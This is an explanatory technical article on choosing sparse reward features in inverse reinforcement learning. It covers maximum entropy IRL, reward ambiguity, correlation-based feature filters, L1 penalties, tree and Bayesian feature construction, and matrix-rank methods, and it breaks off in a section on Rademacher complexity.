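# Sparse feature selection for reward functions in inverse reinforcement learning

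## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and what are reward features?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers a goal from behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which gives each situation a score, and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. IRL starts with recorded behaviour, assumes it is good, and searches for a reward function under which that behaviour would earn a high total. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell presented algorithms for IRL in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They intended the algorithms for acquiring a skill by watching someone who has it and for working out which reward a natural system is optimising.

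Inverse reinforcement learning is useful in practice because people can often do a task far more easily than they can write a reward function for it. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses the example of highway driving. A driver weighs speed against following distance, keeps clear of the kerb and of pedestrians, and perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but neither was confident that he could specify how much each of these things should count.

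Most IRL methods simplify the problem by describing each situation with a list of features, such as speed or lane, and learning only a weight for each one. Someone has to choose which features to include. A long list can express almost any goal, while a short one is easier to fit and read but may leave out something the expert cares about.

### Decision processes and demonstrations

The formal setting is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities T(s′|s,a), the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. It also has a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and a reward function R(s) that assigns a number to each state. In some formulations, the reward also depends on the action.

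A policy π assigns a probability to each action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. The probability of a trajectory is the probability of its starting state multiplied by the probabilities of all the actions and transitions along the way. A trajectory's return is the discounted sum of its rewards, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return.

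IRL keeps all of this except the reward R, and instead has demonstrations, which are trajectories recorded from an expert. The expert may be a person driving a car. In simulated experiments, it is often a program that researchers have trained on a known reward. They then hide that reward from the IRL method.

### Linear rewards and feature expectations

The standard form of the reward is a weighted sum:

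R(s) = θ·φ(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + θ₂φ₂(s) + … + θₖφₖ(s)

Each φᵢ is a reward feature, a function of the state, and θᵢ is its weight. The sum is linear in the weights but need not be linear in the state, because a feature can be any function of the state, such as the square of an angle.

In their driving simulator, Abbeel and Ng used 15 features. Five recorded which lane the car was in, counting off-road on either side as a lane, and ten recorded the distance to the nearest car in the same lane. From two minutes of careful driving, the algorithm produced a weight of about −0.077 on collisions, −0.044 on leaving the road to the left and +0.032 on the right-hand lane. They warned that their theory guarantees nothing about any particular set of weights, although these look like sensible priorities.

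What the theory does guarantee concerns feature expectations. The feature expectation of a policy is the average discounted total of each feature along its trajectories:

μ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ]

Because the reward is linear, the weights factor out of the sum, and the expected return of the policy is θ·μ(π). The return therefore depends on the policy only through the k numbers in μ(π). Averaging over the demonstrations gives an estimate of these numbers for the expert, which is noisy when there are few demonstrations.

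If a learner finds a policy with the same feature expectations as the expert, that policy has the same return as the expert's policy for every θ, including the unknown true one. If the match is only approximate, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the returns differ by at most the length of θ times the distance between the two vectors of feature expectations. When the length of θ is at most 1, feature expectations that are ε apart give returns that differ by at most ε.

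This result is strong, but it has two limits. First, it covers only rewards that are linear in the chosen features. If the true reward contains a part that the features cannot express, Abbeel and Ng show that the possible loss grows with the size of that part. Second, feature expectations depend on the environment, so the same policy has different feature expectations when the transition probabilities change. The learner can match the expert perfectly in one environment without recovering the expert's reward, which it would need to plan in another.

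### Maximum entropy IRL

Matching feature expectations does not single out one policy, since many policies can have the same averages. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settled the choice with a principle from statistics. Among all distributions over trajectories that match the expert's feature expectations, they took the one with the highest entropy, which is to say the one that favours no trajectory more than the match requires. That distribution has the form

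P(τ|θ) = exp(θ·φ(τ)) / Z(θ)

where φ(τ) is the total of the features along the trajectory, here without discounting, and Z(θ) adds up the exponentials over all possible trajectories so that the probabilities sum to 1. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by about 2.7. A clumsy demonstration is improbable under this model but never impossible, which helps with human data.

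Fitting the weights means making the demonstrations as probable as possible. The average log-probability of the demonstrations is

L(θ) = θ·μ̂ − log Z(θ)

with μ̂ for the expert's estimated feature expectations. The derivative of the first term is μ̂. The derivative of log Z(θ) is the average of φ(τ) under the model itself, in other words the learner's feature expectations, μ_θ. So the gradient is μ̂ − μ_θ, expert minus learner, and the algorithm climbs it in steps of size α:

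θ ← θ + α(μ̂ − μ_θ)

For example, suppose an agent starts in place A and can take either a direct route (A, B, B, B) or a slow one (A, A, A, B). The only feature counts steps in B, so the direct route scores 3 and the slow route scores 1. The expert took the direct route in eight of ten demonstrations, for an average of 2.6. At θ = 0, the model chooses each route half the time and averages 2.0. The gradient is +0.6, so the weight θ increases. It settles at about 0.69, where the model also takes the direct route 80% of the time.

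Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The road network had over 300,000 segments, which they described with 22 features for road type, speed, lanes and turns, so the algorithm had to learn only 22 weights instead of one for each segment. On trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a model that picks the fastest route.

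The exponential formula is exact only when actions have deterministic outcomes. For random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied it by the transition probabilities, an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains that maximising the entropy of whole trajectories also favours uncertainty about where an action leads, which biases the model towards risky actions. A later variant, maximum causal entropy, counts only the randomness in the agent's choices.

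### Reward ambiguity

Many different reward functions explain the same behaviour. The simplest example is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. Ng and Russell treated this ambiguity as a key issue from the start. As Jordan Alexander recounted in *Learning from humans* (The Gradient, 2018), they preferred rewards that clearly separate the expert's action from the next best one, and added an L1 penalty (proportional to the sum of absolute values) to push the reward to zero in most states.

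Subtler cases survive such tidying. Take two places, A and B, where the agent can stay or move, moves always succeed, and γ = 0.9. Here are two rewards for the four possible choices:

| | Stay in A | Move from A to B | Stay in B | Move from B to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rewritten reward | 0 | −9 | 2 | 11 |

The best policy under both rewards is to go to B and stay there. The rewritten reward adds 1 for every step the agent stays in B, which is worth 10 in total to an agent already there and 9 to an agent one step away. The penalty of 9 for entering B exactly cancels that 9, and an agent that leaves B receives the same 10 at once. Under either row, the gap in value between the better and the worse action is 0.9 in each state. But someone who read only the second row would conclude that the agent strongly dislikes going to B and strongly likes leaving it.

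The ambiguity is exactly this wide in general. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the full set of rewards behind a given policy, for an expert who maximises reward plus an entropy bonus of weight λ. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the result as a formula:

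r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. For any values v(s), the formula gives a reward that produces exactly the policy π. This leaves one free choice per state, and more demonstrations from the same expert in the same environment do not reduce that number.

Gleave and Toyer point out that this kind of rewriting is harmless in a fixed environment if only the policy matters. Other differences between rewards do change the best policy, though perhaps only in states that the demonstrations never reached. Rewriting also becomes harmful when the dynamics change. Suppose attempts to move from A to B start to succeed only one time in three, and the reward for the move applies whether or not the attempt succeeds. Under the plain reward, an attempt carries no penalty, so the agent keeps trying. Under the rewritten reward, each attempt carries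 a penalty of 9 and gains 6 on average, so the agent stays in A permanently.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) describes a toy problem in which two experts share a reward but discount the future differently, and the learner does not know their discount factors. For every pair of discount factors tested, some reward reproduced both experts' behaviour, but about 40% of these rewards generalised poorly to new tasks.

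One way to identify the reward is to use more varied demonstrations. Cao and colleagues prove that demonstrations under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to an added constant. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reaches a related result for a learner who can choose the environments and needs only a small number of them. But Rolland and colleagues prove that if some part of the state evolves entirely on its own, as the weather or a stock market might, no number of experts is enough to identify an unrestricted reward.

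The other remedy is to restrict the reward to a set of features. With two experts, Rolland and colleagues have to solve for two values per state plus one weight per feature, so each feature they drop removes an unknown while the observations stay the same. The two-place example shows the effect even with one expert. An unrestricted reward has four numbers, and a perfect record of the policy leaves two of them undetermined. If the reward depends only on the place, with one feature for "in A" and one for "in B", the policy determines the two weights up to a constant added to both. If "in B" is the only feature, the policy determines its weight exactly (given γ and λ).

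That last step is a little suspicious, because it used no new evidence. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) describes an agent that goes from A to B, either because it likes B or because it dislikes A. If "in B" is the only feature, the method will infer that the agent likes B. If "in A" is the only feature, it will infer that the agent dislikes A. With only two places, both explanations predict the same behavior. The difference matters if a third place, C, is added and B is closed off, because an agent that dislikes A will then go to C, while one that likes B has no reason to move. The paper therefore classes the assumption that the reward uses few features as a prior, which is brought to the data rather than learned from it and helps if it is true.

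### The claim for small feature sets

Abbeel and Ng ended their 2004 paper by naming automatic feature construction and selection as open problems. Twenty years later Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024), in *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, offered a method for both. The three roboticists, from Aalto and Tampere universities in Finland, generate candidate features from the state variables and their pairwise products, score each candidate separately with a statistical test, and keep the best. They then fit the weights by maximum entropy IRL. (Their paper prints the weight update with a minus sign in front of expert-minus-learner. Taken literally, that would drive the learner away from the expert, so it is presumably a slip in the notation.)

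Baimukashev and colleagues state in their discussion that a "more concise set of features enhances the generalization and robustness of inferred rewards" because, they say, it minimises the impact of noise and spurious correlations. They also say they believe, without stating it as fact, that a compact set makes the reward easier to interpret and shows how the policy approaches the task. They are more cautious about the first claim in their results, where they say only that noise or spurious correlations "may" explain why using all the candidate features failed on one of their three tasks.

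In feature selection, a reward function is sparse when it puts non-zero weight on few of the candidate features. Elsewhere in reinforcement learning, a "sparse reward" usually means one that arrives rarely, such as a reward given only at the end of a maze. A reward function can have either property without the other. In the pendulum task that Baimukashev and colleagues use, the true reward is minus the sum of three squares (angle, angular velocity and torque), so it has few terms but gives a reward at every step. A reward given once, at the end of a game, and computed from a hundred properties of the final position would arrive rarely but depend on many features. The two properties coincide when every region of the state space has its own feature, as in Abbeel and Ng's experiment on a grid of 64 regions, where each region had only a 10% chance of carrying any reward.

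"Generalisation" is the more slippery word, because it can refer to at least three different tests:

- **New trajectories.** The environment and the distribution of starting states stay as they were, and the only question is whether the reward fits more than the particular demonstrations in the sample.
- **New starting states.** The environment stays the same, but the agent begins somewhere that the demonstrations did not cover.
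- **A changed environment.** The dynamics, the layout or the correlations between features differ from those in training, as with the jammed path between A and B.

Success on new trajectories is weak evidence of success in a changed environment. *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation*, a 2020 test suite for algorithms that learn from demonstrations, responded to the complaint that researchers mostly use standard reinforcement learning tasks whose starting states hardly vary, and so in effect test an algorithm in the setting where it trained. Baimukashev and colleagues evaluated their learned policies from 10 different initial conditions in each task. Their demonstrations had also begun from randomly sampled states, so this is mostly a test on new trajectories, perhaps with some new starting states. The physics of their three tasks, which involved a pendulum, a cart and a two-link arm,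 stayed the same throughout.

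## How are a few reward features chosen from many?

Demonstrations contain no rewards, so a method can't choose reward features by checking which ones rise and fall with the reward, as someone predicting house prices can with known prices. Baimukashev and colleagues instead check features against how often the expert visits each kind of state. Visit frequency takes little computation, but it is only loosely related to what the expert wants.

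### The candidate features

Baimukashev and colleagues use the state variables and their pairwise products, including squares, as candidate features, so a state with d variables gives d + d(d+1)/2 candidates. In their cart-pole task, the state has four variables (the position and velocity of a cart, and the angle and angular velocity of a pole balanced on it), which gives 4 + 10 = 14 candidates.

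They support this choice with a short proof. Write the state as a column of numbers s, so that the table ssᵀ holds all the products. Suppose the learner matches the expert's average for every candidate. Then the averages E[s] are the same for both, and so are the averages E[ssᵀ]. The covariance of the state is

cov(s) = E[ssᵀ] − E[s]E[s]ᵀ

Both terms on the right are the same for the expert and the learner, so the covariances are too. The learner's states therefore have the same mean, spread and pairwise correlations as the expert's.

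However, this proof applies to the full list of candidates. After selection, the guarantee covers only the averages of the features that remain. Suppose the method keeps the square of the pole's angle but drops the angle itself. An expert who always holds the pole at 1 degree has an average square of 1. A learner that alternates between −1 and +1 degrees also has an average square of 1, but its mean angle is 0 instead of 1, and the variance of its angle is 1 instead of 0.

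### Scoring features without rewards

The selection step relies on the maximum entropy model, in which log P(τ) = θ·φ(τ) − log Z(θ). The term log Z(θ) is the same for every trajectory. So if a feature has a large weight, trajectories with a high total of that feature should be noticeably more or less probable than others. Baimukashev and colleagues turn this into a procedure:

1. Estimate how common each state is. They place a small Gaussian bump on every state in the demonstrations and average the bumps, a technique that statisticians call kernel density estimation. The estimate P̂(s) is high where the expert's states lie close together.
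2. Give each trajectory a label, log P̂(s₁) + log P̂(s₂) + … + log P̂(sₙ). The label is a substitute for the trajectory's unknown total reward.
3. Add up each candidate feature along each trajectory. The result is a table with one row per trajectory and one column per candidate.
4. Compute an F-statistic between each column and the labels, and keep the features with the highest values.
5. Fit weights to the remaining features by maximum entropy IRL.

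The last step takes most of the computing time because it updates the weights 100 times and trains a policy by reinforcement learning before each update. Scoring the candidates takes a single pass over the table, and doubling the number of candidates only doubles the work. Testing subsets by trial and error would be far slower, because even 14 candidates have 16,383 non-empty subsets, and each would need its own 100 rounds of training and updating.

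### Ranking by F is ranking by correlation

The F-statistic compares the variation that a feature explains with the variation it leaves unexplained. Let S be the total squared variation of the labels around their mean, r the correlation between the labels and one feature, and N the number of trajectories. The best straight line through the data explains r²S and leaves (1−r²)S, which F divides by N−2 to allow for the two numbers that define the line:

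F = r²S ÷ [(1−r²)S/(N−2)] = r²(N−2)/(1−r²)

Because N is the same for every candidate and the right-hand side rises with r², ranking features by F gives the same order as ranking them by their absolute correlation with the labels.

Suppose an expert driver likes progress as much as they dislike jolts, so the log-probability of a trajectory is progress minus jolts minus 8. A third candidate feature, time spent in the shade, is irrelevant.

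| Trajectory | Label (log-probability) | Progress | Jolts | Shade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | −9 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | −8 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | −7 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | −6 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| **Correlation with label** | | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| **F** | | 2.14 | 0.00 | 2.88 |

Shade ranks first by chance because there are only five trajectories, and more data would probably fix that. The correlation of exactly zero between jolts and the labels is more worrying, because the expert dislikes jolts as much as he likes progress. The drives with the most progress also tend to be rough, so the gain from progress offsets the loss from jolts. If this pattern is typical of the expert's driving, more data will not help.

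If the method keeps two features, it keeps shade and progress, which together explain 60% of the variation in the labels, although progress and jolts would explain all of it.

### What the labels measure

The example assumed that the labels were correct. In practice, the method estimates them from how often the expert visits each state, which depends on physics as well as the expert's goals. For example, an uncontrolled pendulum with some friction swings for a while and comes to rest at the bottom. The density of recorded states is highest there, so trajectories that spend longer near the bottom get higher labels, and the squared angle from the bottom correlates strongly with the labels. The method would select that feature even though no goal produced the motion.

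Quadratic candidates make this problem harder to notice. If the recorded states follow a Gaussian distribution, log P(s) is a quadratic function of the state. The labels are then an exact weighted sum of the candidates (plus a constant, if all trajectories have the same length), whatever the expert's reward was. So a close fit between candidates and labels is not evidence that the candidates belong in the reward.

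The second step also multiplies the probabilities of a trajectory's states as if they were independent. Baimukashev and colleagues say they did this to avoid making assumptions about the unknown dynamics, but independence is a strong assumption, since a physical system's next state is usually very close to its current one. Suppose an expert always alternates between two places, A and B. Each place accounts for half of the recorded states, so the formula gives the sequence A, B, A, B a probability of 1/16, the same as A, A, A, A, which the expert never does.

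A third difficulty is that all the trajectories come from the expert. A careful driver never leaves the road, so the total for "off-road" is zero in every demonstration. A feature that is always zero cannot correlate with anything, so the filter will drop it, even though staying on the road is one of the things the driver cares about most.

### The follow-up method

Later the same year, Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection*, presented a revised method and tried it on simulated walking and running robots. (They also print the weight update with a plus sign, which supports the view that the earlier minus sign was a slip.)

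They replaced the independence assumption with a model in which each state depends on the one before it. The conditional probability P(s′|s) equals P(s,s′)/P(s), so the label becomes

log P(τ) = log P(s₁) + Σ [log P(sₜ,sₜ₊₁) − log P(sₜ)]

where P(sₜ,sₜ₊₁) is the joint density of two successive states. In the example of A and B, this gives the alternating sequence a probability of 1/2 and the constant one a probability of 0. The influence of physics remains, because P(s′|s) combines the expert's choice of action with the environment's response to it.

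The joint density is also much harder to estimate because it covers two states at once. A state with 17 variables requires a density in 34 dimensions. In the standard theory, the mean squared error of a kernel density estimate in D dimensions shrinks in proportion to n^(−4/(4+D)), where n is the number of data points. Halving this error takes about 3 times as much data in 2 dimensions and about 700 times as much in 34.

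The second change is to add trajectories from a poor performer to the table. Baimukashev and colleagues trained an agent for only 40,000 simulation steps and gave each of its trajectories a label drawn at random from the range of the lowest tenth of the expert's labels. This helps with the off-road problem, since a half-trained driver will leave the road often and get a low label for it. But the labels are invented, and a mediocre trajectory gets roughly the same label as a terrible one. They also describe the half-trained agent as "sensible but suboptimal" without naming a separate reward for its training. If the agent was trained on the true reward, the selection step used information that would not be available in a real application.

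Third, they added products of three variables to the candidates, so that the list also covers skewness. This makes it much longer. For a state with 17 variables, there are 17 linear candidates, 153 products of two variables and 969 products of three, for a total of 1,139. The counts for their four robots, by the same arithmetic, are:

| Robot | State variables | Candidates up to squares | Candidates up to cubes | Demonstrations | Weights in the final reward |
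|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 77 | 363 | 100 | 10 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 170 | 1,139 | 150 | 16 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 170 | 1,139 | 150 | 12 |
| Ant | 27 | 405 | 4,059 | 150 | 20 |

Baimukashev and colleagues say they score each feature separately because an ordinary regression on all 1,139 candidates at once, with only 150 rows of data, could fit the labels perfectly without learning anything. They add that fitting all the features and repeatedly discarding the weakest would take too much computing.

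They acknowledge that scoring features separately ignores interactions between them, but reply that the later weight-fitting step takes these into account. That is true only for the features that were selected. In the driving example, the weight-fitting step would receive only shade and progress, and could not bring back jolts.

Separate scoring can also fill the list with near-duplicates, because two candidates that carry almost the same information can both score high and take up two places. In the reward that the method produced for HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, 6 of the 12 terms include the same forward velocity. Each of these terms may be useful, but scoring candidates one at a time doesn't measure what each adds to the others.

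Before scoring, the method rescales each state variable to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which reduces the duplication among features. For example, if a speed takes the values 9, 10 and 11, its squares are 81, 100 and 121, and the correlation between the speeds and their squares is above 0.999. After subtracting the mean, the speeds are −1, 0 and 1, their squares are 1, 0 and 1, and the correlation drops to zero.

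### Penalising the weights

An alternative is to put all the candidates into IRL and charge for each unit of weight. The L1 penalty does this by subtracting the sum of the absolute weights, multiplied by a constant β, from the average log-probability of the demonstrations:

θ·μ̂ − log Z(θ) − β(|θ₁| + |θ₂| + … + |θₖ|)

Shehab and colleagues note that penalties based on the L1 norm are an efficient convex substitute for directly minimising the number of non-zero weights, which is in general a hard, non-convex problem.

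The algorithm changes very little. After each ordinary gradient step of size α, it moves every weight towards zero by αβ and stops at zero if the weight would cross it. A weight that is at zero can therefore leave it only if the expert and the learner differ by more than β on that feature. When the algorithm settles, every feature is in one of three positions:

- If its weight is positive, the expert's feature expectation is exactly β higher than the learner's.
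- If its weight is negative, the expert's is exactly β lower.
- If its weight is zero, the two differ by at most β.

These conditions show that penalising the weights is equivalent to relaxing the requirement to match the expert's feature expectations. Maximum entropy IRL requires an exact match without the penalty, but the penalty lets each feature's expectation differ from the expert's by up to β.

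The proof uses Lagrange multipliers, one for each constraint. Each feature now has two constraints: the expert's value may exceed the learner's by at most β, and vice versa. Call their multipliers a and b, neither of which can be negative. The feature's weight is a − b, and the two constraints together contribute β(a + b) to the penalty. The learner cannot be at both limits at once, so at least one multiplier is zero, and a + b therefore equals |a − b|, the absolute value of the weight.

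Even with the looser match, if the true reward is a weighted sum of the candidate features, the learner's return differs from the average return of the demonstrations by at most β times the sum of the absolute values of the true weights.

In the two-route example from section 1, the expert averaged 2.6 and the weight settled at 0.69. With β = 0.2, the weight stops growing at about 0.42, when the learner's average reaches 2.4.

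Suppose the agent also leaves by a red or blue door, and the expert used the red door in six of the ten demonstrations. A learner with no preference uses it half the time, so the difference is 0.1. Without a penalty, the red door would have a weight of about 0.41. With β = 0.2, its weight stays exactly zero.

In the example, the penalty removed the door feature but also reduced the useful weight from 0.69 to 0.42. A common remedy is to use the penalty only to decide which features to keep, and then refit their weights without it. The result also depends on units. Measuring a distance in centimetres instead of metres makes the feature's values 100 times larger, so the same effect on the reward needs a weight 100 times smaller and incurs a smaller penalty. Rescaling the features first solves this.

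The L1 penalty avoids two of the filter's problems. First, it compares the expert with a learner in the same environment. If physics makes a state common, it is common for both, so that effect largely cancels out. Second, it fits the feature weights together. Once progress has a positive weight, a learner that pursues only progress will jolt more than the expert, and this difference makes the weight on jolts negative.

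The drawback is that IRL has to run with all the candidate features, whereas the filter passes on only a handful. The same simulated trajectories supply all the feature expectations, so measuring 1,139 of them is not much harder than measuring 12. But the algorithm must train policies on rewards with many noisy terms, at least in the early rounds, and someone has to choose β, usually by repeating the whole process for several values.

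### Building features from yes-or-no conditions

Some goals depend on combinations of features. In one highway simulation, the expert drives as fast as possible but avoids the two highest speeds when a police vehicle is near. Driving fast and being near the police are bad only in combination.

Listing every conjunction in advance is rarely possible. *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2013) described that highway with 31 basic conditions, covering speed, lane, and distance to four categories of vehicle. Each condition can be required, forbidden, or ignored, so there are 3³¹, or about 600 trillion, possible conjunctions. No filter could score them all, so the algorithm has to build the useful ones as it runs.

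Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2010), start with no features and alternate between two steps. The optimisation step finds a reward that is consistent with the demonstrations and as close as possible to what the current features can express. The fitting step then trains a regression tree on that reward. A regression tree splits the states by one yes-or-no condition, splits each group by another, and so on, until the states in each group have similar rewards. Each final group is described by a conjunction of conditions, such as "fast, and near the police, and not in the left lane", and becomes a feature in the next round. The tree leaves out conditions that don't help to predict the reward.

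On their project page, Levine and colleagues contrast their approach with MMPBoost, an earlier method that adds new features but has no step for choosing among them. MMPBoost trains its new features to separate the expert's path from the best path under the current reward. Levine and colleagues argue that considering only these two paths is too narrow, because a new feature also changes the reward in states that neither path visits. Their own optimisation step covers all states.

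Every state belongs to exactly one group of the tree, so only one feature can be active at a time. This is inefficient when a reward has several independent parts. If the expert cares about two separate conditions, a weighted sum needs one feature for each, while a tree needs a group for each of the four combinations. Choi and Kim allow features to overlap, and give this as the main reason their method did better on a grid world with coloured objects. Their method used 4 features to describe the reward, while the tree method used 21.

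The approach is Bayesian. Before seeing any demonstrations, it assigns a prior probability to every possible set of conjunctions, favouring small sets. One part of the prior makes each basic condition unlikely to be used. Another part, the Indian buffet process, controls the number of conjunctions by going through the conditions in order. The m-th condition joins an existing conjunction with a probability proportional to the number of earlier conditions already in it, and starts on average α/m new ones. With 31 conditions, the expected number of conjunctions is α(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/31), or about 4 when α = 1.

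The algorithm then explores possible rewards by making random changes. It adds or removes a condition, reverses one, or changes a weight, and tends to keep changes that make the expert's actions more probable without complicating the reward too much. Evaluating a change requires solving the decision process again to calculate how good every action would be under the new reward. With 31 conditions and 4 conjunctions, one sweep involves around 300 possible changes.

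The output is readable but sometimes includes irrelevant conditions. In the coloured grid, the true reward depended only on the distances to objects of the first two colours. Two of the four learned features were exactly the right conjunctions, but the other two included a condition about a third colour.

In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2011), Levine, Popović and Koltun model the reward as a smooth function of all the basic features instead of explicitly constructing new ones. Their method learns how relevant each feature is, but it doesn't produce a formula that someone could write down. They also point out that earlier construction methods assume the expert behaves optimally, which real demonstrators often do not.

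### Counting features with matrix rank

Shehab and colleagues consider rewards that change over time, such as those of an agent that explores, becomes thirsty, looks for water and then heads home. They look for the smallest number of features that could explain the behaviour, without using a list of candidates or conditions.

The method represents the reward at each time step as a column of numbers, one for each combination of state and action, and places the columns side by side to form a matrix. The test grid has 25 cells and 5 actions, and the agent acts for 50 time steps, so the matrix has 125 rows and 50 columns. If the reward is always a mixture of two features, "at home" and "at the water", every column is a mixture of the same two columns, which means the matrix has rank 2. Finding the fewest features is therefore the same as finding the matrix of lowest rank.

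The search covers only rewards that explain the expert's policy. Section 1 gave a formula for these, with one free value v(s) for each state. When the reward can change over time, there is one free value for each state at each time step, and the formula places linear constraints on the matrix. The method can search because many rewards explain the same policy, an ambiguity that causes problems for other methods.

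Minimising rank directly is hard for the same reason that minimising the number of non-zero weights is hard. Every matrix has a list of non-negative numbers called singular values, and its rank is the number of them that are not zero. Shehab and colleagues instead minimise their sum, called the nuclear norm. This sum is the L1 norm of the singular values, and using it turns the search into a convex problem that standard software can solve.

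The method measures the number of features by rank, which is precise but doesn't quite capture how readable a reward is. If the reward never changes, all the columns are identical and the rank is at most 1, so even the most complicated unchanging reward counts as a single feature. The features are also not unique, since "home" and "water" span the same set of rewards as "home plus water" and "home minus water". The researchers had to align the recovered features with the true ones before comparing them, and nobody would know the true features in a real application.

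The method also needs an accurate record of the expert's policy, meaning the probability of every action in every state at every time step. When they have only demonstrations, Shehab and colleagues estimate these probabilities by counting, and allow the reward to deviate from the formula by a margin for estimation error, which they set using a standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality. One experiment looked for the moments when the reward changed, using a confidence level of 0.9999. At that level, estimating a probability to within 0.01 takes about 50,000 visits to each state at each time step. The method needed 8 million trajectories to find all the changes reliably in a grid of 25 cells.

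### What each method needs

| Method | Starting material | Knowledge of the environment | Main cost | Judges features together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter (Baimukashev and colleagues) | List of candidates | Simulator, for fitting the weights | IRL on the few features kept | No |
| L1 penalty | List of candidates | Simulator | IRL on all candidates, for several values of β | Yes |
| Regression tree (Levine and colleagues) | Yes-or-no conditions | Full model of states and transitions | An optimisation over all states in every round | Yes, but only one is active in each state |
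| Bayesian conjunctions (Choi and Kim) | Yes-or-no conditions | Full model of states and transitions | Solving the decision process for each proposed change | Yes |
| Matrix rank (Shehab and colleagues) | No list | Full model, plus the expert's policy | Very large numbers of demonstrations | Yes |

For a robot, the choice of method usually depends on the third column. The tree, the Bayesian method and the rank method all work through a finite list of states. Dividing each of HalfCheetah's 17 variables into ten levels would produce 10¹⁷ states, far too many to list. The filter and the L1 penalty need only a simulator that can run a policy and record what happens.

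The two methods can also be combined. A lenient filter could reduce 1,139 candidates to about 100, and an L1 penalty could then choose among those by comparing the expert with the learner. The filter would be less likely to discard an important feature, although it could still drop one whose correlation is near zero, such as jolts.

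## Why would fewer features reduce the effect of noise?

This noise comes from having a limited number of demonstrations. If the same expert repeated a task another 150 times in the same environment, the feature averages would differ slightly. A method robust to this noise would infer nearly the same reward from both sets of demonstrations. Statistical theory covers this case well, but not correlations that are real in the training environment and misleading elsewhere, because those remain however many demonstrations the expert gives there.

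### Errors in the expert's averages

If a feature's total varies between demonstrations with standard deviation σ, its average over N demonstrations has a typical error of σ/√N. With σ = 1 and 150 demonstrations, the error is about 0.08, and halving it takes four times as many demonstrations.

Without a penalty, maximum entropy IRL matches the measured averages exactly, including their errors. If the expert who leaves by a red or a blue door has no preference, he will split ten trips evenly only about 25% of the time. In the other 75% of cases, the method gives the red door a non-zero weight due only to chance.

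Every extra feature brings another error of this kind. Textbook large-sample theory gives the combined effect for a model with k weights, if the model is correct and N is much larger than k. On average, the log-probability of a new demonstration is k/(2N) lower under the fitted weights than under the true ones. For 12 features and 150 demonstrations, this is 0.04, so new demonstrations look about 4% less probable than they should. For 1,139 features it is 3.8, which would make them about 45 times less probable. (With more features than demonstrations, the formula is only a rough guide.)

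*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that for linear rewards this kind of loss shrinks as 1/N, even when no reward in the class reproduces the expert exactly. Earlier guarantees for IRL shrank only as 1/√N. The paper also proves that the squared error in the weights shrinks as 1/N, so the error itself shrinks as 1/√N, like the error in the averages. However, its measure of error largely ignores changes in the weights that barely affect behaviour, so if two features are near-duplicates, one weight can be much too high and the other much too low without breaking the guarantee.

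### When the errors cost something

The errors do less damage to the learner's return than these figures suggest. Suppose the learner matches the measured averages exactly. Its return then differs from the expert's by

θ*·(μ̂ − μ)

where θ* contains the true weights, μ the expert's true feature expectations and μ̂ the measured ones. An irrelevant feature has a true weight of zero, so its error drops out of the sum. A learner that matches all 1,139 averages therefore loses no more return than one that matches only the 12 that count. Using the red door 60% of the time costs nothing if the expert doesn't care about doors.

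Irrelevant features become harmful when no policy can exactly match the measured feature averages, a possibility Abbeel and Ng point out in a footnote. Suppose a driver recorded his trips on unusually cloudy days, so that his average time in the shade is higher than any route in the simulator can provide. The weight on shade will keep growing, and the learner will match progress and jolts less closely in order to match shade more closely. With a thousand irrelevant features, this has many more chances to happen.

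The errors also matter if someone reads the weights or uses them in a changed environment. A small preference for the red door is harmless while both doors are equally close, but it could send the agent on a detour if the red door moves farther away.

### Rademacher complexity

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can fit pure noise. To calculate it, flip a fair coin for each data point, and record +1 for heads and −1 for tails. Then find the function in the class whose values line up best with the coin flips, and average the result over all possible flips:

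R̂(F) = E_σ [ sup (1/N) Σ σᵢ f(zᵢ) ]

Here zᵢ is the i-th data point, σᵢ is its coin flip, and "sup" means the highest value that any function f in the class F can reach.

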